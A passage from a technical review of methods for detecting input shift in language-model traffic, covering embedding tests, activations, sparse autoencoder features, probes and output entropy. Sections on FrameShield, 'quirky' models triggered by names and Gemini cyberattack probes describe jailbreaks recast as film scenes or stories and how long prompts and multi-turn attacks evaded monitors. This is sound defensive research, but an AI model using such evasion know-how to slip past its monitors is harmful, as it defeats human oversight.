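In simulations, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026, *ASK-NN*) found that the best test depends on the type of shift. They drew 250 reference points and 250 current points from two Gaussian distributions in up to 2,500 dimensions. When the means differed, MMD and Hotelling's test detected the difference most often. When the means were the same but the current distribution was wider, counting reference points with reference neighbours worked best, followed by MMD. An older version of this test, which also counts current points with current neighbours, lost almost all its power.

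This is probably because points in a wide, high-dimensional cloud lie far from one another, so points from both clouds tend to have their nearest neighbours in the narrower one. The count for reference points rises, the count for current points falls, and the older test adds the two. By the same reasoning, the new count would fall if the current cloud were the narrower one. The new test raises an alarm only when this count is high, so it might miss users converging on a single template, a case the simulations did not include.

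Zakharov and colleagues also used a multilingual encoder to compare abstracts written by people with abstracts written by GPT-4. Most tests distinguished the two groups with moderate sample sizes. But the new test's theoretical threshold did not reliably give the intended 5% false alarm rate on real embeddings. A threshold computed by randomly reshuffling the pooled samples kept the rate close to 5%. Gerlach and colleagues recommend a similar baseline for word counts.

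Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) provide the most useful comparison for live traffic in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. They looked for people who send a model many queries to train a copy of it. Such queries often look ordinary one at a time, so the detector compares windows of 1,500 queries with normal traffic. The study mixed normal and foreign queries from 14 pairs of sources and set each method's threshold at the 95th percentile of its scores on normal traffic.

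| Foreign share of the window | Flagged by MMD | Flagged by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% |

MMD is probably a better choice than Mahalanobis distance, even for small shares. Mahalanobis distance looks more sensitive to a 5% share, but it also raised far more false alarms. MMD's false alarm rate was well below the intended 5%, probably because the detector averages each window's score over 20 reference batches, while the threshold comes from single comparisons, which are noisier. On five of the pairs, lowering MMD's threshold to the 90th percentile raised detection of a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6%, with a false alarm rate of 1.6%.

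The amount of traffic mattered more than the choice between these two methods. On the same five pairs, with windows of 100 queries, MMD detected a 5% share of foreign queries in only 1.2% of windows. The reference sample also has to be free of foreign queries. When they made up 5% of it, MMD flagged 62.7% of normal windows and only 0.3% of windows with a 5% foreign share, because those windows now matched the reference.

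### Two small studies from 2023

*Detecting Covariate Drift in Text Data Using Document Embeddings and Dimensionality Reduction* (Sodar and Sekseria, 2023) compared three representations on one collection of news articles: TF-IDF compressed to fewer dimensions, doc2vec (an early embedding method) and BERT (a language model from 2018). The reference sample held 15,000 articles with no sports news, and the test samples held 5,000 articles with a varying share of sports. The two drift tests were MMD and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each dimension, corrected for the number of dimensions.

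Nearly every combination clearly detected a 10% share of sports, the smallest share tested, so the study can't show which combination is the most sensitive. The representations gave different results when there was no sports news. The table gives the average p-value over five test samples. A p-value below 0.05 signals a shift, and p-values from a well-calibrated MMD test should average about 0.5 when there is no shift.

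| Representation | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, compressed | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| doc2vec | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.43 |

TF-IDF with MMD thus gave a false alarm at zero drift, which Sodar and Sekseria don't explain. The representation may have been fitted to the reference articles themselves, which would make them look different from new articles of the same kind. That would also explain the low values for doc2vec and the normal ones for BERT, which was trained on other text. Holding out some reference texts for the comparison would test this. Five samples per level from one news collection are too few to rank the representations for prompts.

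The other study, *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (Vargas, Tsou and colleagues, 2023), found a mismatch between the training and test parts of Sentiment140, a widely used dataset. The training part has 1.6 million tweets, labelled automatically by their emoticons, and the test part has 359 tweets on chosen subjects, labelled by hand. The researchers passed both parts through six language models and plotted the two main directions of variation in the final layer's vectors. The parts were visibly separate in five of the six plots.

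A linear classifier on GPT-2's vectors told the two parts of the dataset apart with 91.4% accuracy, a proxy A-distance of about 1.66. But it also reached 86.9% on vectors from an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the separation may therefore come from simple differences in the words, which a representation that needs less compute might also capture. The evidence comes from one dataset, with 359 tweets in one of its parts. The plots were judged by eye, and the vectors come from general language models, not from encoders trained for similarity.

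### Choosing an encoder

Two encoders can rank the same prompts differently. An encoder trained mainly on English may place a German question about kettles further from the reference sample than an English question about painkillers, while a good multilingual encoder would place the painkiller question further away. Frank and Afli found such differences among 16 encoders. Translating the texts sharply lowered the scores of some English-only encoders. Changing the texts' length lowered the scores of nearly all the encoders in the English tests but hardly affected one with 8 billion parameters. In the three families they tested at several sizes, larger encoders scored higher, but their scores fell about as much as those of smaller encoders when the texts changed.

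No embedding was best on every dataset in Xiao and Fan's study either. For spam among text messages, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small averaged an AUROC of 0.58, against 0.91 for an encoder built on Llama 2. But the OpenAI model scored higher on one set of encyclopedia entries, at 0.91 against 0.88. Averaging the token vectors instead of keeping the last one lowered the Llama 2 encoder's spam result from 0.91 to 0.79.

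Nearest-neighbour distance had the highest average score in that study, 0.907, when each method used its best embedding for each dataset. An operator can't pick the best embedding this way without labelled examples of the novel texts. Averaged over all the embeddings, nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.777, slightly below an autoencoder at 0.789.

The choice of encoder seems to matter mainly when the shift in traffic is small. Liu and colleagues repeated their MMD test with five encoders. When 5% of the traffic was foreign, detection ranged from 52.0% with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to 72.1% with e5-base-v2, but at 10% every encoder exceeded 91%. The encoders' ranking also changed, with MiniLM behind bge-small at 5% but ahead of it at 10%. Cao and colleagues replaced MiniLM with the larger E5-Large and still found that people's writing changes more in meaning than language models' writing does.

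The reference sample can matter more than the representation. *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (2025) tested one drift detector on 400 dialogues. With normal messages as the reference, replacing TF-IDF with embeddings raised the detector's balanced score from 0.581 to 0.715. With earlier messages from the same dialogue as the reference, both representations scored about 0.44, no better than always declaring drift at the fourth message.

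An operator can compare encoders by adding known prompts to normal traffic, such as 5% medical questions or 5% questions in German, and measuring how often each encoder leads to an alarm. Seegmiller and Preum take vectors from the language model that answers the prompts instead of using an outside encoder.

### When the encoder changes

Vectors from two encoders are not comparable, even if both encoders are good and their vectors have the same number of dimensions. Each training run produces its own coordinates, so the third number in one vector is unrelated to the third number in the other. After an encoder upgrade, the stored reference vectors can't be used to judge prompts embedded with the new encoder.

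Search engine companies have the same problem with millions of stored vectors, and some researchers have tried to translate between the old and new spaces. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, trained small maps on 20,000 texts embedded by both encoders. In upgrades from MiniLM to MPNet, searches using the map found 95% to 99% of the results that the new encoder would have found by itself.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *When the Bill Falls*. In a typical upgrade, from MiniLM to bge-base, a rotation between the spaces gave 46.8% of the new encoder's recall, and the best of five kinds of map gave 64%. Keeping the old encoder gave 94.7%. The studies used different texts and different definitions of a correct result, which may account for part of the gap. But Vejendla also reports recall of 59% to 72% with no map at all, which is hard to explain because MiniLM's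 vectors have 384 numbers and MPNet's have 768. Zhao and colleagues tested many more pairs of encoders, so their results seem the safer guide.

A monitor's reference sample is small, so if the company keeps the text of its 1,000 launch-month prompts, it can quickly embed them again with the new encoder. Mapping the old embeddings into the new space would save almost nothing, and the map's errors would affect only one of the two samples and so look like a shift. If privacy rules require the company to delete the text, it can run both encoders side by side until it has collected a new reference sample.

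When an outside provider runs the encoder, the company should also embed the same few sentences every day. If their vectors suddenly change, the encoder has changed, and any shift that appears at the same time may come from the encoder rather than the customers.

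## The deployed model's internal activations

An operator who hosts the deployed model doesn't need a separate encoder, because the model already computes vectors when it processes a prompt. Saving them adds little overhead. But as with an outside encoder, the operator has to run the reference sample again whenever the model changes.

### Which vectors to read

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and each layer computes a vector for every token. With 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a prompt of 200 tokens produces about 26 million numbers. To compare prompts, someone building a monitor has to choose a layer and a way to combine the token vectors.

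*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) tested novelty scores from each layer of four text encoders on more than 180 pairs of normal and novel datasets. The last layer, which most earlier work had used, was rarely the best, and the best layer depended on the novel texts, which an operator doesn't have in advance. The study therefore computed a score at every layer and counted a prompt as novel if its list of scores was unlike the lists for reference prompts. This did about as well as picking the best layer with hindsight.

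Newer models have the same problem. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained classifiers to detect false answers from the activations of Qwen3 models. The best layer was typically the 19th of 28 in the smallest model and the 53rd or 57th of 64 in the largest, depending on which token the classifier used. The best layer also came earlier for trivia questions than for medical ones. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) likewise found that the best layer was always intermediate but varied with the dataset and model, and that the choice of token mattered a great deal.

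In most chat models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt. Averaging all the tokens' vectors is a common alternative, but if a user pastes a long warranty above a question, the average will mostly reflect the warranty.

The operator can compare the raw vectors or first project them onto fewer directions. Projections usually keep the directions in which reference prompts vary most, but novel prompts may differ in directions the projection discards.

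### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder makes activations easier to read. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector x from a few items on a long list:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec.

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, and the matrices W and vectors b are learned. Training brings x̂ close to x while penalizing activity in a. The vector a has more entries than x, but the penalty makes nearly all of them zero for any one token. Each entry, called a feature, tends to be active on text with something recognizable in common, such as mentions of dogs.

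In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used 65,536 such features from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B to compare collections of text. For each document, they took every feature's highest value across the tokens. They then calculated the share of documents in each collection where the feature was active, and listed the features whose shares differed most. A language model had labelled the features by comparing phrases that activate them with phrases that don't. The appliance company might use this method to learn that a feature labelled "legal warranties" is active in 12% of prompts, up from 3%.

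When Jiang and colleagues compared texts with known differences, the leading features mostly matched those differences, though some labels were indirect. For instance, a shift to an "organized" tone appeared as a feature for transitions between questions and answers in educational material. Finding differences with a language model alone cost two to eight times as much. Llama only processes the text here, so an API customer could apply the method to prompts meant for a different model. The features would then reflect distinctions that Llama makes, which the deployed model may not make.

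Features can also reveal shifts in how properties combine. The usual measure for a pair of features is the normalized pointwise mutual information,

NPMI = ln( p_ij / (p_i p_j) ) / (−ln p_ij),

where p_i and p_j are the shares of documents with each feature and p_ij is the share with both. In the example where the company's customers moved towards casual orders and formal repairs, the shares of "casual" and "orders" both stay at 50%, but their NPMI rises from 0 to 0.51. Jiang and colleagues tested this measure by planting ten texts with an odd combination, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 others. The feature pairs revealed the combination, while a language model asked to look for correlations found it only for some orderings of the texts.

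Monitoring with features raises two statistical problems. Testing each of 65,536 features separately at the 5% level could produce more than 3,000 false alarms without any shift. Taking each feature's highest value over all tokens also tends to give longer prompts higher scores, as it does with windowed perplexity, so if prompts got longer, almost every feature would appear to increase.

### What the model distinguishes

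The main argument for using activations is that they show which differences between prompts affect how the deployed model processes them. An outside encoder may place German and English questions about kettles far apart even if the deployed model processes them almost identically. The model's answer depends on the prompt only through the activations, so by the data-processing inequality, a shift that leaves the distribution of all the activations unchanged cannot change the distribution of answers. This guarantee doesn't cover a single layer or an average over tokens.

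The main argument against using the deployed model's activations is that training may not teach the model to distinguish some inputs. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes feature collapse, in which a network maps novel inputs to the region that normal inputs occupy. For example, an image classifier that was never trained to tell dogs from cats may map both to the same region.

*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* shows how fine-tuning RoBERTa changes what a distance can detect. The table gives the AUROC of a Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class of normal texts, before and after fine-tuning the model to classify those texts.

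| Normal texts | Novel texts | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.996 | 0.893 |
| News, some classes | News, other classes | 0.550 | 0.877 |

Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa placed all texts from one source in a single cluster, so a new source was easy to detect but a new class of news was not. Fine-tuning split that cluster into one per class. New classes became easier to detect, but texts from other sources now often fell between the class clusters, close to normal texts. A company that fine-tunes its assistant on questions about orders and repairs might therefore make some kinds of new input harder to detect in the assistant's activations.

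Differences between prompts shrink in such cases, but they rarely vanish. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in standard left-to-right models, two different prompts almost surely give different last-token vectors. The proof treats a model as a smooth function of its weights. Two prompts can then share a vector only for a set of weights so small that random initialization has zero probability of choosing one of them, and training by gradient descent doesn't lead to one. In billions of comparisons on six models, no two prompts had the same vector.

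So the last-token vector contains all the information in the prompt, at least before rounding. A shift can still be hard to detect, because the difference it makes can be tiny compared with the ordinary variation among prompts.

Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from its token vectors at one layer. It works through the tokens in order, trying candidates for each until one produces the right vector. An operator whose privacy rules forbid reading prompts should therefore treat stored activations like text.

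### Which anomalies appear at which layer

*How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the choice of layer affects what looks novel. The researchers studied BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, small language models from 2018 and 2019 with 12 layers each. At every layer, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the token vectors from 1,000 ordinary English sentences. They then scored new sentences by summing the negative log-densities of their token vectors. For a single token, this score is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant.

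In the lower layers, the scores mainly reflected how rare each word was. This effect weakened in the upper layers. The researchers then used pairs of sentences in which one was normal and the other contained an anomaly, and measured the average difference in score relative to its standard deviation. In RoBERTa, different anomalies appeared at different depths:

| Kind of anomaly | Example | Where the scores rose |
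|---|---|---|
| Wrong form of a word | "The cats won't eating the food" | From layer 3 or 4 |
| Subject or object that doesn't suit the verb | "The cats won't bake the food" | From about layer 9 |
| Implausible situation | "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime" | At no layer |

For the appliance company, a monitor on an early layer would mostly flag misspellings and unusual product names. A monitor on a later layer might also flag "My kettle ate the invoice". Neither would likely flag "The customer refunded the shop", which is grammatical but reverses the usual roles.

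When Li and colleagues hid the critical word and had RoBERTa predict it, the model still gave "defendants" a higher probability than "sheriffs", and it ranked the plausible word higher in 94% of such pairs. The Gaussian score did no better than chance on the same pairs. A low novelty score therefore doesn't show that a model has failed to distinguish a prompt from normal ones, since the model may represent the difference in a form the score doesn't measure.

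One exception to this pattern is a set of sentences with unsuitable verbs, which produced high scores in early layers. Another is that BERT and XLNet detected only wrong word forms. The best layer for judging which of two sentences was acceptable was the 9th in BERT, the 11th in RoBERTa and the 6th in XLNet, and accuracy fell sharply at the last layer in all three. An operator can infer little from these layer numbers about a current model with several times as many layers.

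Adding up token scores worked better than taking the highest one. In RoBERTa, the sum had an accuracy of 0.830 and the maximum had 0.773. But the sentences in each pair were almost the same length. Real prompts vary in length, so a sum would mainly separate long ones from short ones.

### Summaries and translations

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) compared activations with perplexity in two models, one that summarized BBC news articles and one that translated English into French. Both models had an encoder that read the input and a decoder that wrote the output. The researchers averaged the encoder's last-layer vectors to represent the input and the decoder's to represent the output. Perplexity here measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own summary or translation, not to the prompt.

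They used a relative Mahalanobis distance,

RMD(z) = d(z)² − d₀(z)²,

where d is the distance from the training data and d₀ is the distance from a broad collection of web text. The subtraction works like a likelihood ratio, because a squared Mahalanobis distance is a negative log-density under a Gaussian, up to scale and a constant. A document with squared distances of 900 from the training data and 950 from the web text scores −50. Another with 880 and 700 scores 180, so it looks more novel despite being closer to the training data. The table gives AUROC.

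| Task | Novel texts | Perplexity of output | Input, plain distance | Input, relative distance | Output, relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| Summaries | Other news publishers | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Summaries | Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Summaries | Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
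| Translation | Medical texts | 0.363 | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| Translation | Koran | 0.657 | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.939 |
| Translation | Film subtitles | 0.359 | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.959 |
| Translation | Reddit comments | 0.633 | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.922 |
| Translation | Law | 0.392 | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.355 |

Relative distance clearly beat perplexity on every test set except law. Perplexity often detected novel texts worse than chance, because the model's outputs tended to have lower perplexity on novel texts than on normal ones. Given CNN articles, the summarizer sometimes wrote only "All images are copyrighted", a fluent sentence unrelated to the news.

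No method detected the legal texts. Ren and colleagues point out that these texts shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test set did. Their translations were also among the best, so an operator worried about bad translations would have lost little by missing this shift.

A domain classifier trained to separate the training vectors from the web-text vectors did even better on CNN and Daily Mail articles, reaching 0.997 from the input alone. But it scored news from other publishers about the same as chat dialogues, whereas relative distance ranked that news between BBC articles and the dialogues. That ranking is useful to an operator who wants to accept small departures from the training data and refuse large ones.

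Perplexity still contained information that distance lacked. On BBC articles, it correlated with human ratings of the summaries (a rank correlation of 0.256), while distance did not. On chat dialogues, the correlation for perplexity dropped to 0.068. Across all the datasets, adding the two rankings raised the correlation from 0.300 for perplexity alone to 0.415.

### Models that switch between two ways of answering

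The shifts in Ren and colleagues' experiments are visible in the text itself. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) asked whether activations reveal a change in how a model answers when the prompts look almost the same. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. They fitted detectors to easy prompts with Alice-type names and tested them on hard prompts with unseen names of both types.

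Besides raw activations and sparse autoencoder features, they tried attribution, which estimates how much the answer would change if part of the model's internal computation were replaced. They also measured how easily such replacements could mislead a classifier trained to predict the model's answers. Another method used a normalizing flow, a network that transforms activations to follow a simple distribution. The scores included Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor (which compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours) and the number of autoencoder features that had never been active on the easy prompts.

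The task and the model mattered more than the method. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |
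| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |

Llama's record was poor partly because it had not learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks, so there was nothing to detect. But it had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, and detection was still near chance. The science questions were also flawed because more than 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones "false". Normal prompts had therefore shifted too, and a detector had to distinguish that shift from the one of interest.

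Changing the score made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on raw activations correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the count of new autoencoder features. Johnston and colleagues conclude that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions. The correlations show only that the detectors succeed on the same tasks, since two detectors with equal AUROC can flag different prompts. Still, an operator should probably choose autoencoder features because they are readable, without expecting better detection. Attribution was more distinct, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did slightly better than chance where activations did not.

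Relative Mahalanobis distance did well on summaries and translations but performed poorly in preliminary tests here. Its background collection represents text in general, which helps little when normal and anomalous prompts contain the same kinds of question.

Detectors did better when they also had a batch of unlabelled test prompts, which an operator comparing two samples always has. A score based on directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted prompts averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance.

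Detection was usually easier in an earlier version of the task that used only the names Alice and Bob. Some of the apparent success came from recognizing a name rather than detecting a different way of answering. The same confusion can occur in live traffic, where an unusual vector may reflect a change in wording that doesn't affect the answer.

### Separating a prompt's goal from its framing

One way to reduce this confusion is to isolate the relevant part of the activations. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) does this for jailbreaks that keep a harmful goal but present it differently, for instance as a scene in a film script. Its detector, FrameShield, looks for anomalies only in the framing.

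It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrites prompts to give the same goal in many framings and the same framing with many goals.
2. A small network learns to turn the model's activations into a goal vector and a framing vector. Training pulls together the goal vectors of prompts with the same goal, and does likewise for framing. It also discourages overlap between the two vectors and requires that together they can rebuild the original activations.
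3. FrameShield takes the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts, rescales them to have equal spread in every direction, and discards the directions that originally accounted for 80% of the variance.
4. The squared length of what remains is the novelty score, and the threshold is the 95th percentile.

The score is a squared Mahalanobis distance restricted to the directions in which harmless framings vary least. The usual projection instead keeps the directions of greatest variance. Because the score discards those directions, it would miss a jailbreak that differs from harmless prompts only along them.

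Farzam and colleagues compared FrameShield with JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads activations, on their own collection of prompts. With the last layer, FrameShield's accuracy ranged from 0.58 to 0.82 across eight models, and it beat JBShield on seven. With a layer chosen for each model, its accuracy ranged from 0.74 to 0.94, and it beat JBShield on all eight. Choosing the layer raised accuracy from 0.58 to 0.80 for Llama 2 7B but lowered it from 0.82 to 0.76 for Llama 3 8B, perhaps because training had gone badly at some layers. It also requires known examples of the harmful prompts the detector is meant to find.

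Goal and framing are far from fully separated. In Llama 3 8B, framing explained 22% of the variance in the framing vector and goal explained 18%, so an unusual goal could raise the score even when the framing is ordinary. The training prompts also came from collections built for safety research. In live traffic, a customer who writes a complaint as a film scene might set off the detector, while someone who asks for a false refund receipt in plain words probably would not.

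### Probes and long prompts

Operators who have labelled examples can train a probe, a classifier that takes activations as input. A novelty score measures any departure from the reference sample, whereas a probe learns the differences that separate its labelled classes. A probe can therefore ignore a new topic or language and still flag an attack. But it learns from a fixed set of prompts, so input shift can make it fail.

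Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured such failures at Google DeepMind. Their probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and look for requests to help with cyberattacks. The simplest is a linear probe, which computes

f = (1/n) Σ wᵀx_j,

the average over all n tokens of a weighted sum of each token's activations. An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns which tokens should count most. The researchers trained most probes only on short prompts, then tested them on long ones that combined a request with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

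| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention probe on windows of 10 tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
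| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a classifier | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

The linear probe fails because averaging over the prompt dilutes the attack, just as a short strange passage barely changes whole-prompt perplexity. Using the highest-scoring tokens avoids the dilution but, like windowed perplexity, raises more false alarms on long prompts. Windows of 10 tokens gave a better balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

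Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations of million-token prompts didn't fit in the processors' memory. Flash Lite's results show that reading the text instead of the activations doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Kramár and colleagues found other shifts harder to fix. The windowed probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

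A company that relies on a probe therefore still has to monitor for input shift, and a very simple representation is enough to detect some shifts. If prompts grow from a few hundred tokens to several hundred thousand, token counts will show that the inputs now differ from the probe's training data. The probe's own scores may not reveal the shift, because the attacks it misses score like harmless prompts.

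## The model's outputs as a signal

An API customer can't read a model's activations but usually has a log of its answers. The customer can therefore look for input shift with little extra work by comparing this month's answers with last month's. The idea comes from work on classifiers, whose outputs are labels that are easy to count.

### Black-box shift detection

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. About 0.1% of the patients in its training data had pneumonia, and for several months it detects pneumonia in about 0.1% of new patients. Then, in January, the rate jumps to 5%. The classifier has not changed, so the X-rays must have. This inference follows from the data-processing inequality, because applying the same classifier to two sets of inputs cannot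 make their distributions more different.

The reverse inference, from unchanged predictions to unchanged inputs, isn't valid in general. Lipton and colleagues proved that it is valid under three conditions:

1. The shift is a label shift, so the inputs for each correct label y have the same distribution as before.
2. Every label that occurs in the current data also occurs in the reference data.
3. The classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it predicts each label for each correct label, has an inverse.

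The shares of the predicted labels ŷ are then

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ | y) q(y),

where the sum runs over the correct labels. Because the matrix has an inverse, only one set of true shares can produce a given set of predicted shares. So if the predicted shares are the same as before, the true shares are too.

The classifier doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose the appliance company's classifier flags 90% of messages about returns and wrongly flags 10% of the others. When returns make up 10% of messages, it flags 18% of all messages. If it later flags 34%, the new share of returns, r, satisfies 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.34. This gives r = 0.3, so the share has tripled. A classifier that flagged 18% of both kinds of message would flag 18% overall whatever the share of returns, and its confusion matrix would have no inverse.

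The guarantee doesn't cover other kinds of shift, such as one kind of question replacing another that gets the same label.

### A comparison on images

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues tested whether a classifier's outputs can also detect shifts that break these conditions. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, each with ten classes. They simulated several kinds of shift:

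- random noise at three strengths
- rotating, moving and zooming images by small, medium or large amounts
- adversarial changes, which are small alterations computed to fool a classifier
- removing some or all of the images in one class
- altering images and also removing some of one class, or all classes but one

Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. The researchers compared eight representations. The first five were the raw pixels and four compressions of each image to 32 numbers: principal components (the directions of greatest variation), a random projection, a trained autoencoder and an autoencoder with random weights. Two more came from a classifier trained on the reference images, using either its ten class probabilities or only its predicted label. The last was the output of a domain classifier trained to tell reference images from current ones.

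For representations with several coordinates, they ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each coordinate and divided the 5% significance level by the number of coordinates. For predicted labels, they used a chi-squared test, and for the domain classifier, they checked whether its accuracy was better than chance. The table gives the share of shifts detected with different numbers of current images, averaged over five random splits of the data.

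| Representation | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Random projection | 15% | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| Trained autoencoder | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted label | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

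The class probabilities did best at every sample size. They did much better than the predicted labels, probably because an image can drop from 99% "cat" to 70% "cat" without changing its label. The domain classifier needs some of the images for training, which would explain why it did so badly with small samples.

But the ranking depends on the test. When the researchers used MMD on all the coordinates together, the untrained autoencoder did best, detecting 61% of shifts with 1,000 images, compared with 50% for the class probabilities. The averages also depend on which shifts the researchers simulated. With 10,000 images, the class probabilities detected the strongest noise every time but the weakest noise only 10% of the time.

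Removing images of one class is a label shift, so the guarantee from Lipton and colleagues can apply. Tests on the class probabilities detected it only 40% of the time with 1,000 images and 70% with 10,000. The guarantee concerns full distributions rather than the finite samples used here. Some of the shifts were also tiny, since removing a tenth of one class lowers that class's share only from 10% to about 9.1%.

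The tests also detected a shift between MNIST's official training and test sets, which are supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. To check whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the domain classifier most confidently classifies as current and measuring the original classifier's accuracy on them. The shift in MNIST was harmless by this measure.

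### Why text may be different

Rabanser and colleagues left text to future work, and there are good reasons to doubt that their main result carries over to an assistant. Their classifier turns every image into ten probabilities, whereas an assistant writes answers of varying length from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. An assistant also usually samples its tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

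The simulated shifts also mostly damaged the images, which tends to make a classifier less certain. A new topic doesn't damage a prompt, and an assistant built to answer questions about kettles may answer one about painkillers just as confidently. A classifier's confidence can also fail to reflect changes that are irrelevant to its labels, as Arora and colleagues found with film reviews.

Without a fixed set of labels, an operator has to summarize the answers some other way. The main options are to measure how certain the model is, how often it refuses, how much it writes and what its answers are about.

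### Entropy

The entropy H of a language model's next-token probabilities measures uncertainty about the next token. It is 0.69 nats if two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and 0.06 nats if one has 99% and the other 1%. Entropy is high when many continuations are plausible, either because the model hasn't learned the answer or because the task allows many good answers. A poem can begin in many ways, so more requests for poems could raise average entropy even if the model writes them well.

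*DriftGuard* (2026), a monitor for classifiers of toxic comments, subtracts the average entropy of the classifier's predictions on a reference batch from the average on a current batch. With two classes, a comment rated 2% likely to be toxic has the same entropy as one rated 98% likely. If clearly toxic comments replaced clearly harmless ones, this difference would stay near zero. *DriftGuard* therefore also tracks changes in the predicted risk of toxicity.

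API customers who get log-probabilities can estimate entropy from the 20 most likely tokens. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) computed several statistics of the entropies across each answer and trained a small classifier to predict the answer's quality from them. It also averaged these predictions over categories of chat prompts. For some models, the averages correlated at up to 0.91 with scores from a language model acting as a judge, but the link held for only four of the nine models tested. On science and mathematics questions, the averages could be accurate even when the predictions for single answers were close to chance, because errors cancel out over many answers. Entropy may therefore be more useful for comparing groups of prompts than for judging a single one.

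Some monitors track log p(w) + H, where w is the token the model chose and H is the entropy of its next-token distribution. This sum is a poor choice for detecting input shift because, if the model samples from its own distribution, the expected value of log p(w) is −H and the sum averages zero whatever the prompt. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out that a model stuck in a loop is almost certain of each repeated token, so both terms are close to zero. On synthetic token streams, a monitor of this kind caught only 42% of such loops and raised false alarms on 63% of healthy streams.

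### Confidence and energy

Confidence, the probability of the most likely option, works best when a model chooses from a fixed list. *SHIFT-JEV* uses such a list and records both confidence and the margin between the top two options. In a long answer, average confidence partly reflects how many tokens are easy to predict, such as those in the second half of a common phrase.

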